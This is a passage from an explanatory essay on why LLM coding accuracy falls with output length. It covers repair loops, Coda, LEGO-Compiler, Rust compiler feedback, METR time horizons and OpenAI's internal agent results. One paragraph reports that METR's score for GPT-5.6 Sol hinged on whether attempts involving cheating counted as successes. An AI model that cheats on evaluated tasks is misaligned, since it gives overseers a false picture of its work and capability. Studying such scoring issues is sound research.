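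The differences on medium problems were only 2% to 6%, partly because the average includes the correct programs, and these models solve many more of the problems than Tian and Zhang's did. Mistral-Large was one of the two exceptions on hard problems. Its correct programs averaged 32 lines, compared with 26 for all its programs. Huang and colleagues suggest that failed programs may be short because they are incomplete.

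### Why output length is a poor measure

The length of a generated program depends partly on whether the model interpreted the problem correctly. A model that misinterprets the problem may write a long program that adds special cases to a bad approach, or a short one that returns an empty list. In both cases, the length is a result of the failure, not its cause. A careful solution can also be longer than a careless one, as in the two prime-number functions that Codex wrote.

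Do and colleagues grouped the Scratch programs by the length of the reference, which avoids this problem because it is fixed before the model starts. But that length still depends on who wrote the reference. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that five models failed more often on mathematics problems with longer reference solutions, but cautions that length reflects the author's style and level of detail as well as the difficulty of the mathematics. In *PBEBench* (2025), models had to find a chain of rules that explains a set of examples, and they sometimes found a correct chain shorter than the reference.

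Translation removes some of the difficulty because the source program already contains the algorithm. In *Enhancing LLMs in Long Code Translation through Instrumentation and Program State Alignment*, Li, Du and Li (2025) tested translation between C++, Java and Python on programs of hundreds to thousands of tokens. The computational accuracy of CodeLlama-7B fell almost to zero above 1,024 input tokens. Stronger models lost about half of their accuracy as programs approached 4,096 tokens. If length alone caused the stronger models' loss, they would make about one fatal error in 6,000 tokens, compared with about one in 100 for TransCoder's translations from C++ to Python.

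Most of the failed translations that Li and colleagues examined failed every test, not just a few unusual ones. A single fatal error can cause a program to fail every test, but longer programs may also contain more features that are hard to translate, so these results don't fully isolate the effect of length either.

Changes to existing functions provide another comparison, because the function's length can vary while the change stays small. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 real changes from eight open-source C projects. The median bug fix was four lines, but the model had to write out the whole corrected function.

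| Model | Average function length, successes | Average function length, failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 lines | 106 lines |
| Ministral3 | 57 lines | 94 lines |
| Qwen3-Coder | 102 lines | 151 lines |

The researchers judged success by reading the code, because many of the projects' tests did not check the change. GPT-4o made 75 changes to the video software FFmpeg. The researchers could test 56 of them, and all 56 passed, but only 10 of the 75 were correct.

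In a longer function, the model has to copy more code without mistakes, and the bug is also harder to find. Success did not fall steadily with length, since it was lower for very small functions than for somewhat larger ones. GPT-4o also succeeded more often at adding new functions, which had a median of 15 lines, than at fixing bugs (52% compared with 30%). It succeeded on 13% of the changes to FFmpeg and 15% of those to the security library wolfSSL, but on 35% to 60% in the other six projects. If FFmpeg and wolfSSL have longer functions, part of the apparent effect of length is a difference between projects.

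### A test that would separate the causes

Statistical controls can help separate the effect of length from other kinds of difficulty. *PBEBench* estimates the effect of a chain's length together with the effects of interactions between its rules, such as one rule producing the text that a later rule changes. Both longer chains and these interactions reduced success. Such an analysis can account only for the kinds of difficulty it measures.

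An experiment could instead hold difficulty fixed by asking a model for the same three unrelated scripts twice, first in separate answers and then together in one, and comparing the two versions of each script. Scratch suits this because a project can contain several scripts that run independently. Unlike the software bugs that Fang and colleagues combined, these scripts would not interfere with one another.

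If the model got each of three scripts right 80% of the time in separate answers, and length only added chances for error, it would get all three right in one answer about 51% of the time. A lower figure would mean that writing a longer output makes the model less accurate. Changing the order of the scripts would show whether a script fails more often when it comes third than when it comes first, as it should if the model follows the prompt less closely as it writes.

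## Programs built with compilers, tests and repair

The formula (1−e)^L describes a model that writes a program from the first token to the last without checking it. Coding agents instead compile their code, run tests, read the error messages and try again, so an error makes the final program incorrect only if it remains after these steps.

### How checks change the length curve

If an agent finds and fixes each error with probability r, errors survive at a rate of e(1−r) per token. The chance of an entirely correct program is then

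$$P(\text{all right}) = \big(1-e(1-r)\big)^L$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token program is right 0.7% of the time without repair, 37% of the time if repair fixes 80% of errors (r = 80%), and 61% if it fixes 90%. Accuracy still falls exponentially with length, but repair multiplies the length at which a program has a given chance of being right by about 1/(1−r). With r at 90%, the length that gives a 50% chance rises from 69 tokens to 693, while BLEU rises only from 97.5 to 99.75.

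A model can also discard a failed program and write a new one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average. For a program of L tokens with an error rate of e per token, retrying the whole program therefore takes an average of L/(1−e)^L tokens, which grows exponentially with length. If the model can check parts of m tokens separately and rewrite only the ones that fail, it takes L/(1−e)^m tokens, which grows in proportion to length. The table compares the two methods at an error rate of 1%.

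| Program length | Tokens written if the whole program is retried | Tokens written if 50-token parts are retried |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 273 | 165 |
| 500 | 76,100 | 826 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 million | 1,653 |

The 500-token program takes 152 attempts on average as a whole, but each of its ten parts takes only 1.65.

These figures assume perfect checks. If the check on each part misses 10% of faulty parts, about 6% of the parts it accepts are wrong. The finished program is then right 53% of the time at 500 tokens and 28% at 1,000. Retries remove the errors that the checks can detect, but the remaining errors still make correctness fall exponentially with program length.

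### Coda

Results from Coda, an early decompiler, show how well the repair formula fits. *A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Coda turns assembly into C-like code in two stages. One neural network writes a first version of the program, called a sketch. Ten others then look for mistakes by comparing the original assembly with the assembly that the sketch compiles to. They mark suspect tokens and suggest replacements.

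Coda tries the suggestion with the highest confidence, recompiles the program, and counts the edits needed to turn the new assembly into the original. It keeps the change if that number has not gone up. It repeats this for up to 30 rounds, stopping early if the two assemblies match.

The edit count is an overlap score, and its partial credit is useful here. A sketch with three errors will probably still fail its tests after one is fixed, so the tests can't confirm that the fix was right, but the edit count should go down.

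The sketches had an average token accuracy of 96.8%. Repair raised the share of correct programs from 30% to 82%, and from 12% to 61% for a weaker version that treats code as a plain sequence of tokens. Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it was identical to the reference, so these shares measure exact match rather than computational accuracy.

The table gives the better version's results on six sets of random programs. "Calls" are calls to mathematical functions, and "expressions" are ordinary operations such as addition and comparison. The fourth column shows how many sketches would be identical to the reference if errors were independent. The last column gives the value of r that would explain the improvement, calculated as 1 − ln(after)/ln(before).

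| Programs | Average tokens | Token accuracy | Identical if errors were independent | Identical before repair | Identical after repair | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, short | 42 | 99.7% | 89% | 64.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Calls, long | 89 | 98.6% | 29% | 51.8% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Expressions, short | 57 | 94.7% | 4% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 89% |
| Expressions, long | 111 | 91.9% | 0.01% | 2.6% | 56.4% | 84% |
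| Both, short | 72 | 97.9% | 22% | 43.2% | 89.2% | 86% |
| Both, long | 142 | 93.2% | 0.005% | 4.9% | 67.2% | 87% |

Before repair, most of the sets have more identical programs than independent errors would allow, which again suggests that errors cluster in certain programs.

The implied r is between 84% and 89% in all four sets that contain expressions, even though the long programs are about twice the length of the short ones. It is also close to the share of first errors that the ten networks detected in those sets (85% to 90%), so Coda's success seems to have depended mainly on finding the errors. Long programs still did worse after repair, as the formula predicts for a constant r.

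Few coding tasks allow such a strong check. Coda starts with the assembly that its program should compile to, and Fu and colleagues assume that it also has the compiler settings. Someone who describes a new program in words can't supply either.

### Translating a program in pieces

*LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses general-purpose language models to compile C into assembly. The model first gives every variable a unique name, works out how the data are laid out in memory, and assigns each variable a location. The system then splits the program into blocks, such as the body of a loop. The model translates each block separately, using the same variable locations throughout, and the system joins the results. If the assembled program fails, the model gets the error message and has up to five rounds to repair it.

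Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared this with translating the whole program directly, and with following the same steps without splitting the program. All three methods included the repair rounds. ExeBench consists of real C functions, each with ten tests, and Csmith generates random programs to expose faults in compilers.

| Test | Direct | Step by step | Step by step, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
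| ExeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| ExeBench, GPT-4.1-mini | 78.9% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| 40 Csmith programs | 10% | 32.5% | 62.5% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system also compiled 94 of the 96 functions in AnsiBench, a collection of standard C programs. Splitting programs let it handle ones nearly ten times as large.

The saving from retrying single parts can't explain this improvement, because LEGO-Compiler tests the program only after joining the blocks. If the error rate per token, e, were constant, splitting alone wouldn't make a correct program more likely. Ten 50-token blocks would all be correct with probability ((1−e)^50)^10 = (1−e)^500, the same as for one 500-token program. The model must therefore make fewer errors per token in short blocks, or repair them more easily.

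This is some of the best evidence that length itself makes models less accurate, since the program is the same in both cases. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that in long translations the models lost track of which part of the source they were translating. Some long outputs also hit the model's length limit, which splitting avoids.

### Compiler feedback before the program is finished

An ordinary compiler checks a complete program, so a model may write hundreds of lines after a mistake before it gets an error message. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues describe a way to get the message earlier for Rust programs. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about memory use, which prevent many bugs but make valid code harder to write.

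The tool adds missing brackets to the unfinished program and puts placeholders where code is still to come. The ordinary Rust compiler then checks the result. The placeholders fit whatever type of value the program needs, so the tool is designed to produce an error only if no continuation could make the program valid. If there is an error, the model receives the message and starts again.

The tests had seven models translate C libraries into Rust and write small programs with recently changed library functions. The table gives averages over all models and both tasks.

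| Compiler feedback | Does not compile | Compiles but fails tests | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 7.7% | 26.4% |
| After the program is complete | 20.7% | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| During and after writing | 13.1% | 23.9% | 63.0% |

Earlier messages were also easier to use. They listed an average of 5.5 separate errors, compared with 13.8 for complete programs, where one mistake often causes several errors. In a separate analysis of faulty files, the tool typically reported an error three lines after its source, while ordinary compilation reported it 89 lines after. Feedback during writing also saved time overall, because the models stopped working on programs that could no longer compile.

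The weakest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, benefited least. Its compiler error rate on the task with changed library functions was 43.3% with either kind of feedback. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues note that weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning after a restart. The retry arithmetic holds only if attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a library function can fail in the same way every time.

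Compiler feedback removed most compiler errors, but it did not make the compiled programs more likely to work. Of the programs that compiled, 77% passed their tests with no feedback, 75% with feedback at the end, and 73% with feedback during writing. Claude Opus 4.8 had compiler errors in 2.6% of its translations from C, but only 62.3% of its translations passed the tests. A compiler can reject a number where the program needs text, but it can't detect that a programmer wrote `>` where the program needs `<`.

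### Agents and the time horizon

Agents that work on whole software tasks use all these methods and can run for hours. The length of the final code is a poor measure of such a task, so METR measures how long a person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

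To measure an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve for its success rate against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

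Human time also differs from program length. A programmer can spend a day finding a bug and fix it by changing one token, or write 200 lines of routine code in an hour. METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat something short. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are hard to divide into independent parts, which makes the saving from checking parts separately hardest to get.

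| Model | Reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or over 270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The recent values are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The test included few very long tasks, and many of the human times for those tasks were estimated rather than measured. When METR introduced the version of the test used for this model, it acknowledged that the test contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026).

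The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because METR's measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts that involved cheating (METR, 2026). According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the horizon is 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is far above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable for that set of tasks.

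Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's result is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months.

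The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are consistently wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. Other choices matter less; METR (2026) estimates, for example, that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

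### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the length model to these results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. For a task of t minutes and a 50% horizon of h minutes, the success rate is then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is (1−e)^L with L measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in tokens. Ord found that it fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues well, and suggested that longer tasks contain more steps at which a single failure makes the whole task fail. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other tasks.

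In this model, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

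Agents can face a constant risk and still recover from some mistakes. If they repair a constant share of their errors, the remaining ones still produce an exponential decline, as they do in Coda's results. An agent's half-life therefore depends on both how often it errs and how well it repairs its errors.

GPT-5's results on individual tasks are hard to reconcile with the same risk of failure per minute on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes on every task, it would succeed on each of these between 40% and 63% of the time. With METR's usual six runs per task, fewer than 7% of tasks would have the same result every time, but about two thirds did. Tasks of similar length clearly differ in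 difficulty, so the average success rate falls partly because a growing share of tasks are ones the agent can't do at all, even with retries.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If the risk of failure per minute of human time were constant, a model that completes 90% of 3-minute tasks would complete only 35% of 30-minute ones. Fithian's results mean that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

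In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, errors in the record made models less accurate. Long tasks may also suffer from this effect, because an agent that repeatedly tries to fix a program builds up a record of failed attempts. If those failures make the next attempt worse, r falls as the work goes on, and success declines faster than it would if r stayed constant. Models that reason before answering were not affected in that test, so this may matter less for current agents.

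### Research work inside OpenAI

METR's main results come from self-contained tasks with automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers work that the company's researchers handed to agents. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These rates are far lower than would be expected from METR's horizons. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, about one work week, should complete 95% of three-hour tasks. Completing 46% of them implies a half-life of about 2.7 hours. The same calculation gives 1.4 hours for March, so the half-life took about seven months to double, roughly twice as long as METR's horizons took to double.

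Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison uses estimates for these models rather than direct measurements by METR, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

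Part of the gap probably arises because METR gives its agents and human testers the same complete instructions, while an OpenAI researcher knows the project and may leave much unsaid. The kind of task also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Another likely reason is the lack of automatic checks. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. The new tasks in its November update show a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. An agent can't run a test to find out whether its research idea is good, so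 r may be close to zero for this kind of work.

### Errors that repair leaves behind

Repair can't remove an error that no check detects. More attempts don't help, because the agent stops as soon as the program passes. They can even do harm if the tests are weak, since every retry is another chance to write a wrong program that passes. If an agent writes its own tests and has misunderstood the task, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and its wrong program will pass them.

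Parts that each pass their own checks can also fail to fit together. One function may return a distance in metres while another expects feet, even though both pass their own tests. LEGO-Compiler failed in a broadly similar way on the main function of a program called Hint. The model made a mistake in the shared map of variable locations, so a block could follow the map correctly and still be wrong.

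The number of possible mismatches can grow faster than the program. A chain of ten parts has nine connections, but if every part can affect every other, there are 45. If each connection has a 2% chance of a mismatch, the chain fits together 83% of the time and the fully connected program 40%. With twenty parts, the figures are 68% and 2%.

A test of the whole program can reveal a mismatch between parts but may not show which part to change. Rewriting one part until it passes its own test won't help, because it already does. The agent has to change the interface between the parts, then recheck every part that relied on the old interface.
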